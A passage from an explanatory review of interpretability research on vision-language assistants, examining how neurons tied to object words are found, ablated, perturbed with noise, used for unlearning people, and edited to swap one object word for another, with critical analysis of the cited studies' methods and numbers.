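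Any neuron with a positive activation would therefore score higher for its "related" words, even if it had nothing to do with the picture. The size of the gap shows that the output vectors strongly favor some words, but it isn't evidence that a "cat" neuron is active only for cats. The figures for 50 words are also suspect because each is one fifth of the figure for ten words, after rounding, as if someone had added up ten scores and divided by 50.

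Pan and colleagues also compared the nouns within a single caption. For a picture of a hotel lobby, the top neuron for "desk" had a normalized score of 1.00 for "desk" and at most 0.01 for the seven other nouns, such as "angels" and "plant". This is a weak test because the neuron's output vector hardly promotes "angels", so the score for that word would be close to zero even if the neuron stayed fully active.

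The exceptions are more informative. In a caption about a man with a computer and a keyboard on his lap, the top neuron for "lap" scored 0.25 for "lap", 0.17 for "computer" and 0.07 for "keyboard". It may be a neuron for laptops that also raises the score of "lap".

### Word pieces and translations

Pan's word lists give a more direct view of what the neurons promote. Many contain pieces of words, like the "to" neuron for "toy". Others contain words with the same meaning in several languages:

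| Noun in the caption | Assistant | Some of the entries one top neuron promotes |
|---|---|---|
| motorcycle | LLaVA | mot, Mot, motiv, Motor |
| knife | InstructBLIP | kn, Kn, Bla, Knight |
| pitcher (a plant) | InstructBLIP | pitch, ML, itch, baseball |
| church | mPLUG-Owl2 | Church, churches, Kirche, chiesa |
| surface | LLaVA | surface, surfaces, superficie |

The picture for the "pitcher" neuron shows a pitcher plant, but the neuron's list includes "baseball", which relates to the other meaning of the word. Editing this neuron to remove the plant from captions might instead change how the model writes about sport. Editing the "mot" neuron could similarly affect "motivation", and might not stop the model from calling the motorcycle a bike.

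The "church" neuron looks like a better target for removing a concept. An edit there might carry over to the plural and to answers in German or Italian, but it is also harder to confine to one English word. Translations don't always cover the same things, either. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) could use the word "phone" to locate both a mobile phone and a landline in a picture, but with a Chinese word for mobile phones they could locate only the mobile.

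A neuron whose list of promoted tokens includes several languages isn't necessarily multilingual. If the unembedding rows for "church" and "Kirche" are similar, any output vector that promotes one will tend to promote the other. The list therefore can't show whether the neuron helps to produce "Kirche" in a German caption.

Some rows of Pan's appendix table are wrong and shouldn't be used. For a picture of a motorcycle near a beach, the InstructBLIP rows repeat LLaVA's neurons and scores exactly, and list LLaVA's "beach" neurons under "ocean". These rows include neurons in layers 33, 34, 36 and 39, although InstructBLIP's language model has only 32 layers. In the mPLUG-Owl2 rows for another picture, the neurons for "man" have the same numbers and scores as those for "grass", but different word lists.

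In LLaVA, unit 2461 in layer 27 promotes "dog", "dogs" and "Dog", and is one of the neurons the paper shows for a picture of a dog. It is also the top neuron for "cat" in a picture of a cat in a birthday hat. If this isn't another copying error, the neuron represents something broader than either word, perhaps pets, and an edit meant to change descriptions of cats could easily affect descriptions of dogs too.

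### Detecting an object and naming it

So far, "standing for the object" has meant both being active when the object is there and promoting its name. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) focused on activity in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and, for each of its 352,256 neurons, examined the 50 examples that activated it most. About 5.5% of the neurons were clearly active on both image tokens and text, 5.4% on image tokens only and 14.2% on text only. One neuron was active on both a pile of doughnuts in a photograph and the word "doughnuts" in the photograph's description.

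Neurons active on both were more common in the higher layers, where Pan also found most of the top neurons. This is some evidence that neurons in those layers can represent more than a string of letters, but exactly what they represent is still hard to determine. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe what each neuron responds to, then checked how well the descriptions predicted its activations. For the neurons active on both, the average correlation was only 0.235, so a label like "doughnuts" leaves most of a neuron's behavior unexplained.

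Work on text-only models suggests that good detectors are often poor places to intervene. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied Google's Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal state into simpler features. Each feature has an activation and an output vector, much as a neuron does. They gave every feature in their sample two scores:

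- The input score is high if the words that activate the feature are also the words it promotes.
- The output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce those words.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, where output scores were close to zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Amplifying a layer-8 feature that detects the word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school" over and over. Amplifying a layer-22 feature for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. When Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores, steering the text towards a topic worked two to three times better.

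These are features of a text-only model, so the result may not carry over to neurons in a vision-language assistant, but it resembles the difference between Schwettmann's early neurons and Pan's late ones. The early neurons may be better evidence that the model has recognized a cat, while editing the late ones may be a better way to change the word it outputs for the cat.

Word lists also seem more useful for predicting a unit's effects than for explaining what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on the words a feature promotes usually predict its effect on the output better than descriptions based on the inputs that activate it. These predictions were noticeably worse, though, for features in feed-forward layers than for features in the residual stream.

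### Changing the language of the answer

Asking about the same picture in another language is a good way to separate an object from its name, because only the word changes. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Language-Specific Layer Matters*, asking LLaVA-1.5-7B questions in English and five other languages. Among the neurons active for English, the proportion also active for the other languages rose with layer depth to a peak. This fits the idea that deeper layers use a representation shared between languages. But the researchers counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero and did not look at individual objects, so we can infer little from the result about any particular "cat" neuron.

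Evidence on specific groups of neurons comes from text-only models. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons linked to one type of fact. Switching them off also lowered accuracy in nearly all of the other languages tested. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes different neurons, which move a shared meaning into the part of the model's internal space that belongs to one language. An assistant could easily contain both types.

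*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most convincing separation of object and word in an assistant. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of colored shapes and asked, in English, German, French or Chinese, which shape had a certain color. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from one run into another with a different picture and language.

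Copying 32 attention heads that read the picture made the model name the other picture's shape in 82.0% of cases, without ever changing the language of the answer. Copying a different set of 16 heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. When the researchers copied these 16 heads but held the last three feed-forward layers at their original values, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases. The model thus seems to carry the shape and the language separately and combine them into a word in its last feed-forward layers.

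The original 32 heads changed a drawn object in only 9.8% of cases, but a set chosen specifically for drawn objects did so in 86.1%, again without changing the language.

The experiment also shows that an English word at the top of a neuron's word list doesn't mean the neuron is tied to that word. When the question was in German, the shape's English name was always at the top of the list for the combined output of the 32 heads, yet the model answered in German. Such a neuron may represent the object, which later layers can name in another language.

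Gandikota and colleagues ran another test, which resembles a targeted edit. While the model processed questions in German, French or Chinese, they added to the residual stream a vector that promotes a new English noun. When they added it at layer 26 of 36, the model named the new object in the language of the question 74.6% of the time. When they added it later, after the language heads had acted, the model wrote the English word 69.2% of the time.

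Gandikota and colleagues worked with attention heads and whole layers, so they did not show that any single neuron stands for an object or a word. Their result is still a reason to consider which layer an edited neuron is in. A targeted edit to an output vector also adds a push towards a word such as "monkey" to the residual stream. If LLaVA works similarly, a push from a middle layer could replace the cat with a monkey in the description, whatever language the user chooses, while the same push from one of the last layers might insert the English word "monkey" into a German sentence.

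## What does a description lose when neurons are switched off?

A high attribution score only predicts that the caption depends on a neuron, and researchers test this by switching the neuron off. The object's word then often disappears, but the model usually names something else in its place. Researchers have also compared the chosen neurons with random ones, though this is a weaker test than it sounds.

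### Removing neurons from GPT-J

Schwettmann and colleagues used GPT-J and its image encoder to caption the COCO validation photographs. For each caption, they ranked the neurons by gradient score for the first noun, then set the top ones to zero, from 50 neurons up to 6,400, which is about 1.4% of the model's 458,752. Setting 6,400 to zero lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Setting the same number of random neurons in the same layers to zero barely changed it.

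An 80% fall in a word's probability can come from a fairly small change in logits. If the probability of "dog" drops from 50% to 10%, its odds against all other words go from 1:1 to 1:9, so its logit has fallen by about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) relative to the others. The model always picked the most probable word piece, so a fall of that size could remove the word from one caption and leave it in another, depending on how close in probability the next-best word was.

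The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* contains the new captions for eight pictures. Six of them are:

| Original caption | 100 neurons removed | 400 removed | 6,400 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a lion and a zebra | a lion and a lioness | a tiger |
| a man and his horse | the soldiers on the road | the soldiers | the soldiers |
| the facade of the cathedral | the facade of the church | the exterior of the church | the exterior |
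| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak on a lake | a girl in the water |
| a cake with a message written on it | (unchanged) | (unchanged) | the day |
| the bridge at night | the bridge | the bridge | the night |

All eight captions kept their first noun when 50 neurons were switched off. The noun first disappeared at between 100 and 3,200 neurons, depending on the caption, though "dog" returned at 200 and disappeared again at 400. When 6,400 random neurons were switched off instead, seven captions stayed the same, and the eighth changed from "the facade of the cathedral" to "the facade".

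Other parts of the description often changed before its first noun. In the surfing picture, the researchers had scored neurons for "man", but after they removed 50 neurons, the description still included a man, now in a kayak on a lake. In the cathedral picture, they had scored neurons for "facade", but "cathedral" changed. So the neurons that score highest for one noun also seem to affect the rest of the description. This is plausible for neurons at the image tokens, because every later word in the caption can draw on those tokens. However, Schwettmann and colleagues don't state whether they silenced the neurons only at the image tokens or at every position.

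They also repeated the experiment with only those neurons whose word lists are mostly English. Captions again changed strongly on average. In the eight examples, the first noun lasted longer than in the original experiment in five cases and disappeared sooner in three. Eight examples are too few to rank the two sets of neurons, but they don't suggest that neurons with readable word lists matter more than the others.

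The averages for whole captions are harder to interpret because they use BERTScore, which measures how similar the new caption is to the old one and hardly distinguishes a less detailed caption from a false one. "The bridge" scores 0.70 against "the bridge at night", and it is true but less detailed. "A lion and a zebra" scores 0.71 against "a dog with a cat", though it is false.

### Why another object takes the word's place

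The softmax function always distributes a total probability of 1 over the vocabulary, so any probability that "dog" loses goes to other words. Suppose only three words are possible, with logits of 5 for "dog", 4 for "lion" and 0 for "bridge". Their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and under 1%. If removing neurons lowers the logit of "dog" by 2, "lion" rises to 72% and "bridge" only to about 1%. The model now writes "lion", although the logit of "lion" is still 4.

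Related words are likely to be the runners-up because most of the evidence for an animal remains. Ablation doesn't change the image tokens, and the attention heads and remaining neurons still process them. Many neurons also promote several related words. For one of the supplement's pictures, the highest-scoring neuron promotes "animals", "embryos", "kittens" and "mammals". Removing neurons like this one also lowers the scores of the runners-up, which may be why captions drift further from the picture as more neurons are removed. In the captions, the cake becomes a man who likes football when 3,200 neurons are removed, and "the day" when 6,400 are removed.

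Grammar also affects what the description loses. The model has to continue the words "A picture of", so it needs a noun even when it has little basis for choosing one. It can drop phrases at the end of the caption, and "at night", "during the match" and "with a message written on it" all disappear without a replacement.

This explanation fits the captions, but Schwettmann and colleagues did not test it. They could have done so by recording the second most probable noun before ablating any neurons. If "lion" already ranked second, ablation only moved it up to first.

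Unlike a targeted edit, ablation gives no control over what replaces a word that someone wants to keep out of captions. "The church" is an acceptable substitute for "the cathedral", but "a lion and a lioness" is a hallucination that the original model did not produce.

### Noise on five neurons

Pan and colleagues changed far fewer neurons, but more drastically. For each noun in a LLaVA caption, they took the five neurons with the highest direct scores and added Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) to every entry of their output vectors. LLaVA then captioned the picture again.

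One picture shows a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" produced a fluent description of what might be a palm tree, with no mention of the sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "leaves" removed the leaves from the caption and left it mostly fluent, but it placed the tree next to Homosassa, Florida. Noise on the neurons for "tree" produced repetitive text about "Hamon's Garden", and noise on those for "branches" produced a string of meaningless syllables. Noise on five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

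Pan and colleagues give no success rate, but their examples cover 22 nouns in five pictures. The noun disappeared from a mostly readable caption in 15 cases and stayed in four. In the other three, the caption became unreadable. Some of the readable captions also lost or gained other details. Adding noise to the neurons for "street" left the street light in the caption but turned a tower with a ball on top into a building with a clock tower. Adding noise to the neurons for "man" changed the man to "a person", the kind of loss of detail that ablation often caused in GPT-J.

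Noise and ablation are different tests. If *w* is the output vector, *a* the activation and *e* the noise, the neuron now adds:

*a* × (*w* + *e*) = *a* × *w* + *a* × *e*

Ablation would remove the neuron's contribution, *a* × *w*, whereas noise leaves it and adds a random term. The output vectors in this version of LLaVA have 5,120 entries, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.5 × √5,120, or 36. Pan and colleagues don't give the length of the original vectors, but weights in models of this kind are typically a few hundredths, which would make the vectors one or two units long. If so, the noise is much larger than the neuron's own contribution, and the experiment is closer to replacing the neuron with a much stronger random one than to removing it.

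That would explain the collapses without assuming that the "branches" neurons affect grammar. The change is also in the stored weights, so it affects every position where the neuron is active, including the words LLaVA has already written, and one nonsense syllable can lead to more. Tests with less noise would have shown whether the word disappears before the sentence breaks down.

### Would any strongly active neurons do?

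Both experiments used random neurons for comparison, but most neurons are nearly inactive on any given input, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, plotted activations in the language and vision layers of an assistant and found a sharp peak at zero. Noise also has little effect when a neuron is nearly inactive, because the formula above multiplies the noise by the activation. Pan's noise adds a vector of length 107 to the residual stream when the activation is 3, but one of length 0.36 when the activation is 0.01.

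The chosen neurons tend to be strongly active, because activation is a factor in both attribution scores. The experiments therefore compare active neurons chosen for "dog" with mostly inactive neurons not chosen for any particular concept. Schwettmann and colleagues matched the two groups by layer but not by activation. The results show that the chosen neurons matter more than typical ones, but switching off any set of strongly active neurons could produce part of the effect.

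This is a practical concern for at least one of LLaVA's neurons. Unit 212 in layer 39, the punctuation neuron, ranks high for "toy", "fence", "dirt" and "fists". It is also the most active neuron when LLaVA writes "church" for one picture. Adding noise to the top five neurons for any of the first four words would also affect this neuron, and might well disrupt the caption whatever the picture showed.

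Sato and Takagi's experiment gives some evidence of unspecific damage, since adding noise to the neurons selected by the gradient score also spoiled most captions for pictures of other objects. The related substitutes in GPT-J, such as "a lion and a zebra", look more like the loss of something specific. But anything that made the model worse at recognizing what is in a picture could also produce such substitutes.

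Studies of text-only models have used stricter controls:

- **Matched activity.** *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested 26 features linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers compared them with random features that were active equally often and equally strongly. Removing the chosen features greatly reduced self-correction, while removing the matched ones did not.
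- **Matched size of change.** *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons tied to one language. Shifting random neurons in the same layers by the same normalized amount caused only about 1% of the damage.
- **Many random sets.** In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model relied on heavily, so a single random set can be a misleading baseline. One of its tests compared the neurons for each concept with 320 random sets. At the end of training, removing the chosen neurons did more damage than every one of those sets for 8 of 16 concepts.

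The first two results suggest that a real effect can survive a fair comparison, and the caption results might too, but the margin can be small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that replacing the activations of the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement with an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88%, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%.

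That experiment used an average because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is usually around 1, setting it to zero puts the model in an unusual state instead of merely removing information about the picture. The choice between zero and the average made little difference for most of the models in the agreement study, whose average activations are close to zero. The two kinds of ablation agreed least in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero.

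A language model's overall functioning can also depend on a handful of neurons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) calls them keystone neurons, because switching them off makes the model collapse, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same type of module does limited harm. If one of Pan's sets of five included such a neuron, the gibberish would be little evidence that the set was specifically linked to trees or branches.

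A better control for captions would be easy to build, because the attribution step already provides the necessary values. For each chosen neuron, researchers could pick another in the same layer with a similar activation on the same picture but a gradient, or a direct contribution to the word, close to zero. If removing these control neurons left "dog" in the caption, the objection would be much weaker.

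### Removing people from a model

The most developed use of neuron removal in assistants is unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. This knowledge is usually about people rather than objects. MLLMU-Bench, the main benchmark for this, has 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities, each with a picture and at least 14 questions. Researchers train an assistant on the invented people, then try to make it forget some of them (the forget set) and still remember the others (the retain set).

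Liu and colleagues introduced a method called MANU for this task. Earlier methods often made a model forget a person when it saw the picture, yet it could still answer the same questions from text alone. MANU therefore records every feed-forward neuron's activations in both the language model and the image encoder, once with pictures and once with text only. It gives each neuron four importance scores, based on:

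- the difference in average activation strength between the two kinds of input;
- the difference in how often the neuron is clearly active;
- the spread of its activations;
- the difference in its squared activations.

MANU adds up the four scores, divides the total for the forget set by the total for the retain set, and sets the weights of the highest-ranking neurons to zero.

MANU favors neurons that respond differently to pictures and text, which is an odd way to find multimodal neurons. If a neuron's average activation is 3 with pictures and 1 with text, its first score is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If it averages 2 with each, the score is 0. Three of the four scores work like this, so a neuron that responds equally to a person's photograph and written description gets almost all its importance from the fourth score, the spread.

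It still has an effect. Liu and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B forget 10% of the invented people and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

| Neurons removed | People to forget | People to remember | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Removing 2% of neurons is fairly selective, lowering accuracy by 10.8 points for the people the model should forget and by 1.8 points for those it should remember. Removing 10% lowers accuracy by only another 3.6 points for the first group but another 10.7 for the second, so the two groups end up almost level. Even the best setting leaves much of the knowledge the model should forget in place. On general reasoning and helpfulness, MANU did about as well as a system prompt that told the model not to reveal personal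 information. Liu and colleagues call the work preliminary and have not tested whether an attacker could recover the forgotten facts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that scoring neurons one at a time misses how they work together across layers. Their method, MIP-Editor, builds a path through the model:

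1. It goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron that most increases the joint score of the path so far. For the language model, the score adds up gradients as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. For the image encoder, it uses squared gradients.
2. It sets the activations of the neurons on both paths to zero.
3. It trains only those neurons. For people the model should forget, training pushes the internal state at one layer towards a random direction. For the others, it keeps the state close to the original.

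The first step takes a lot of computation because, as described, it needs several forward and backward passes for every candidate neuron. When the task was to forget 5% of the people, the change in accuracy on questions with pictures varied a lot. CLEAR is a second benchmark, with 200 invented authors.

| Model and benchmark | People to forget | People to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MLLMU-Bench | 39.2% to 4.8% | 37.7% to 58.2% |
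| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | 56.8% to 38.4% | 51.6% to 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CLEAR | 72.3% to 3.2% | 73.4% to 24.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEAR | 44.7% to 6.4% | 43.5% to 52.7% |

The paper's headline figures come from the first row. On CLEAR, Qwen lost about two thirds of what it should have kept. Li and colleagues treat CLEAR as supplementary evidence because small changes to the training settings often make models collapse on it.

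The rise from 37.7% to 58.2% is not a gain in general ability, because MIP-Editor trains on the retain set and these questions are about the same people. The experiments include no benchmark unrelated to the invented people, so the harm to the model's other abilities is unknown. The 4.8% is also strange, because MLLMU-Bench measures accuracy with multiple-choice questions, and guessing would score higher unless each question had more than 20 options. The edited model must be failing to give a valid answer or picking the correct one less often than chance. A model that had never been trained on information about the person would do neither.

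Removing neurons does not cause the forgetting on its own. When Li and colleagues left out the third step for Qwen on MLLMU-Bench, accuracy on the people to forget was 43.6%, slightly higher than before any change. When they instead applied the random-direction training to the whole model, accuracy fell to 8.0% on the people to forget, but also to 14.7% on the people to remember. It therefore seems that the training causes the forgetting, and that choosing neurons helps mainly by limiting the loss of accuracy on the people to remember. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which removes neurons only from the image encoder, also reports its best results when fine-tuning follows the removal.

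Li and colleagues ran MANU on LLaVA for comparison and found hardly any forgetting. Accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.0% on questions with pictures and from 50.4% to 48.8% on text questions. Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 51.7% to 41.3%, averaged over both kinds of question, for the same model, benchmark and share of people. Li and colleagues do not list the share of neurons MANU removed, and a difference in that share could explain the gap. Until the gap is explained, the evidence for MANU's selectivity at 2% comes only from its developers' own tests.

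As in GPT-J, a model that has lost the right answer tends to give another one. In one of Li's examples from CLEAR, the original description was of Hina Ameen standing in a rocky landscape with a book. After MIP-Editor, Qwen described Maria Garcia in a lush meadow with a map. Li and colleagues count such answers as successful forgetting, and the name is gone. But the rocks and the book were visible in the picture and not private, so the edit protected the person's identity by making the model describe the scene wrongly.

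## How is one object word replaced by another?

Ablation removes "cat" from a caption, and the model fills the gap with the next word in its ranking. A targeted edit is meant to replace "cat" with a chosen word. Pan and colleagues got the idea from the noise experiment, in which random changes to five output vectors sometimes removed a word but left the sentence fluent. They reasoned that a calculated change might insert a chosen word instead.

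### The algorithm

Suppose LLaVA has written "a white" and is about to write "cat", but someone wants it to write "monkey". The edit has six steps:

1. Take the five neurons with the highest attribution scores for "cat" in this caption. Note each neuron's activation *a* at the position where the model is about to write the word.
2. Look up two rows of the unembedding, *s* for the source word "cat" and *t* for the target word "monkey".
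3. For the first neuron, start with a change Δ of zero. Δ is a vector of the same length as the neuron's output vector *w*.
4. Calculate a loss, a number that gets lower as the neuron favours "monkey" more.
5. Adjust Δ by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Pan and colleagues take 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.001.
6. Add the final Δ to the stored output vector and go on to the next neuron.

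The loss in step 4 is:

loss = *a* × ((*w* + Δ) · *s* − (*w* + Δ) · *t*) + 4 × (size of Δ)

The first part is the neuron's direct contribution to "cat" minus its direct contribution to "monkey", both after the change. The second part is a penalty, with a weight of 4, meant to keep the edit from becoming so drastic that it disturbs other words.

The search for Δ never runs the model. It needs only the five activations already computed in the attribution step, the five output vectors and the two rows. This means that the edit takes very little compute, but also that the procedure doesn't check whether the caption has changed.

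### What the edit adds to a neuron

The loss is easiest to follow if "size" means the squared length of Δ, a common choice for such penalties. Setting the gradient to zero then gives the best change exactly:

Δ = *a* × (*t* − *s*) / (2 × 4)

The toy neuron from earlier has an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.4, 0.1). The row for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "monkey" is (0, 1), so *t* − *s* is (−1, 1) and Δ is 2 × (−1, 1) / 8 = (−0.25, 0.25). The output vector becomes (0.15, 0.35). The neuron's contribution to "cat" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and its contribution to "monkey" rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

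Gradient descent is unnecessary here because the formula gives the same result in one line. Each descent step closes 0.8% of the remaining distance to the best Δ, so after 1,000 steps only about 0.03% of the original distance is left.

The formula does not include the neuron's own output vector, so any neuron with an activation of 2 would get the same change of (−0.25, 0.25), whether it promoted "cat", "traffic" or a line break. The edit keeps the neuron's old output and adds a vector that shifts the output from "cat" towards "monkey" whenever the neuron is active. The attribution score is used only to choose which neurons to edit.

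An edited caption is poor evidence that the five neurons had anything to do with cats, because on the photograph used for the edit, five equally active neurons with unrelated word lists would deliver the same direct push. Pan and colleagues compared adding noise to the chosen neurons with adding it to random ones, but they report no such comparison for targeted edits. The choice of neurons should matter more on other pictures, where a good "cat" neuron will be active when there is a cat and inactive otherwise.

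The strength of the push depends heavily on the activation. Before the edit, the toy neuron favoured "cat" over "monkey" by 0.6, and afterwards it favours "monkey" by 0.4, a shift of 1. With an activation of 4, the shift would have been 4, because the activation both scales Δ and multiplies the neuron's new output vector.

Five neurons like the toy neuron would together shift the difference between the two words' logits by 5 toward "monkey". If "cat" was ahead by 3 logits, the edit would succeed, but if it was ahead by 8, the model would still write "cat" unless later layers amplified the shift. A third word could also end up with the highest logit, since the loss compares only two. One penalty weight can't suit every pair of words and every picture. Pan and colleagues write that they used these settings "for most images", so they must have used others for the rest, but they don't explain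 how they chose them.

### The penalty as printed

The published formula does not square the length of Δ, and neither does the earlier preprint, *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023). Leaving the length unsquared changes what the algorithm does.

With an unsquared penalty, the first part of the loss and the penalty both grow in proportion to the length of Δ, so whichever is stronger at one length is stronger at every length. The push towards "monkey" has a strength of *a* times the distance between the two unembedding rows, and the penalty pushes back with a strength of 4. For the toy neuron, the distance is √2, or about 1.41, so the push towards "monkey" is 2.83. This is weaker than the penalty, so the best Δ is zero, and gradient descent would only jitter within 0.01 of it.

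At an activation of 3, the push is 4.24, which exceeds the penalty, so the loss keeps falling as Δ grows and there is no best change. The size of the edit therefore depends on the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, Δ has a length of about 0.24, and 2,000 steps would roughly double it.

The table shows the toy neuron's contributions to "cat" and "monkey" after 1,000 steps with each penalty, for three activations.

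| Activation | Before the edit | Squared penalty | Penalty as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 1.4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.4 and 0.6 | −2.1 and 5.1 | −16.6 and 19.6 |

The printed penalty would leave weakly active neurons alone and change strongly active ones enormously, even though it is meant to prevent drastic edits. The intended penalty was therefore probably squared. The instructions for the project's code, *MM_Neurons* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), don't resolve this because they give commands for preparing a model and finding neurons, but none for editing. Anyone repeating the experiment has to pick a penalty and should report which one they used.

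### Cats, clocks and iPhones

Pan and colleagues tried the edit on three assistants, using the photograph of the white cat and four target words. Before the edit, LLaVA and InstructBLIP described "a white cat sleeping in a tree", and mPLUG-Owl2 described the cat as being on a tree branch.

| Target | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping on a tree branch |
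| clock | a white clock sitting on a tree stump | a white clock sleeping in a tree | a clock clocking in a tree trunk |
| iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump | a white iPhone sitting on a tree branch |
| food | a white food in a tree | a white food sleeping in a tree | a white food food sleeping on a tree branch |

All 12 captions name the target, and none mentions a cat. The monkey captions read most naturally, probably because a monkey can do what the cat was doing. "Food" doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence, and no model corrected the sentence.

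The appendix adds 60 edits of LLaVA's captions, covering 12 nouns in four pictures. The target word appears in all 60, though in eight captions only as part of a longer word. The source word survives in two, both of them edits of "trees". Some of the results are fluent and others are barely readable:

| Source | Target | Edited caption, or its beginning |
|---|---|---|
| man | woman | a woman standing in a forest, surrounded by trees and rocks |
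| boat | plane | a bridge over a body of water, with a plane flying… |
| water | fire | a bridge over a large body of fire… |
| boat | horse | a horse-drawn carriage traveling on a bridge… |
| floor | ship | a small white dog standing on a ship shipment |
| dog | bag | a white bag bag bag… |
| bridge | floor | a floor with a view of a floor, a car… |

Pan and colleagues chose which examples to print and don't say how many edits they tried or how many failed, so the examples can't be read as a 100% success rate. Counting successes would also require a stricter rule than whether the target word appears in the description, since "a horse-drawn carriage" contains "horse" but is a poor result when the target is a horse.

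A difference between the preprint and the published paper suggests that the printed captions depend on tuning. In the preprint, editing LLaVA to replace "cat" with "clock" produced "a clock clockwise, a clock on a tree, and a clock in a tree". In the published paper, the same replacement produced a much more sensible caption about a clock on a tree stump. Both versions list the same usual settings, and in both the model always picks the most probable word piece, so an identical edit should have given an identical caption. Something about the edit must have changed, perhaps the penalty weight or the number of neurons. The preprint also includes a fifth target, "computer", which made LLaVA describe "a white computer mouse resting on a tree branch".

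### Why the rest of the sentence changes

The edit is meant to replace one word, but LLaVA also changed "sleeping in a tree" to "lying on a tree stump". Once the model has written "a white iPhone", that phrase affects the probability of every later word. Ordinary text describes iPhones as lying somewhere but rarely as sleeping, so "lying" becomes more likely relative to "sleeping".

The edit does not change the image tokens, which still represent a sleeping animal. Later words therefore depend on both the new noun and the original picture, and which has more influence varies. When the new noun was "clock", LLaVA went on to write words that suited a clock, but InstructBLIP kept describing the animal's pose and so wrote that the clock was sleeping.

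A description can become less accurate when the model adapts it to the new word. In one example, LLaVA had described "a large, fluffy white dog" on a wooden deck. After an edit from "dog" to "mouse", it described a large mouse with a white face and a brown body. The caption now also has the wrong colour, which would be a new mistake for someone who only wanted to correct a single misidentified object.

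Generation order can't explain changes that come before the edited word. LLaVA's original caption for another picture was "a small white dog standing on a tiled floor". Four of the six edits that replaced "floor" also added "wearing a pink dress" before the replacement. The dress may well be in the picture, since the captions from several edits of "dog" also include it. But editing the neurons for "floor" shouldn't affect whether the caption mentions the dress.

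A likely explanation is that the edited neurons are active at more than one position and make the target word more likely each time. If they are active early, the target can enter the sentence too soon, which may be why mPLUG-Owl2 dropped "white" and wrote "a clock". If they are still active after the model has written the target, the model may write it again. Five of the 60 captions in the appendix repeat the target immediately, like "bag bag bag". To test this, researchers could record the activations of the five neurons at every position in the caption.

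Feucht and colleagues instead edited the visual information in Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the vector for one concept with the vector for another in the image tokens. When they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", the model described a surreal revolver modified to resemble a full-sized car. The image tokens still contained the wheels, licence plate and driver, which the model had to reconcile with the revolver. When they replaced "ant" with "iPod", the model described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish.

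In these captions, the new object takes on the old object's visible features. Pan's edit mostly makes the sentence fit the new word. Feucht and colleagues also ran their edit on 256 random images, a much larger test than Pan's, and found that vectors from certain attention heads worked better than rows of the unembedding. This result casts some doubt on whether *t* − *s* is always the best direction for an edit, although they edited image tokens and Pan's method acts through neurons in the language model.

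### From one bird to another

Pan and colleagues edited LLaVA on one photograph of a bird, then captioned two more pictures with the edited model to see whether the edit carried over. They tried two targets, "cat" and "horse".

| Picture | Before the edit | After bird to cat | After bird to horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach (used for the edit) | a bird walking on the beach near the water | a cat walking on the beach near the water | a horse on the beach, walking through the water and enjoying the waves |
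| Bird in a city puddle | a bird, possibly a pigeon, standing in a puddle… | a cat sitting in a puddle of water | a horse in a pond, surrounded by leaves and water |
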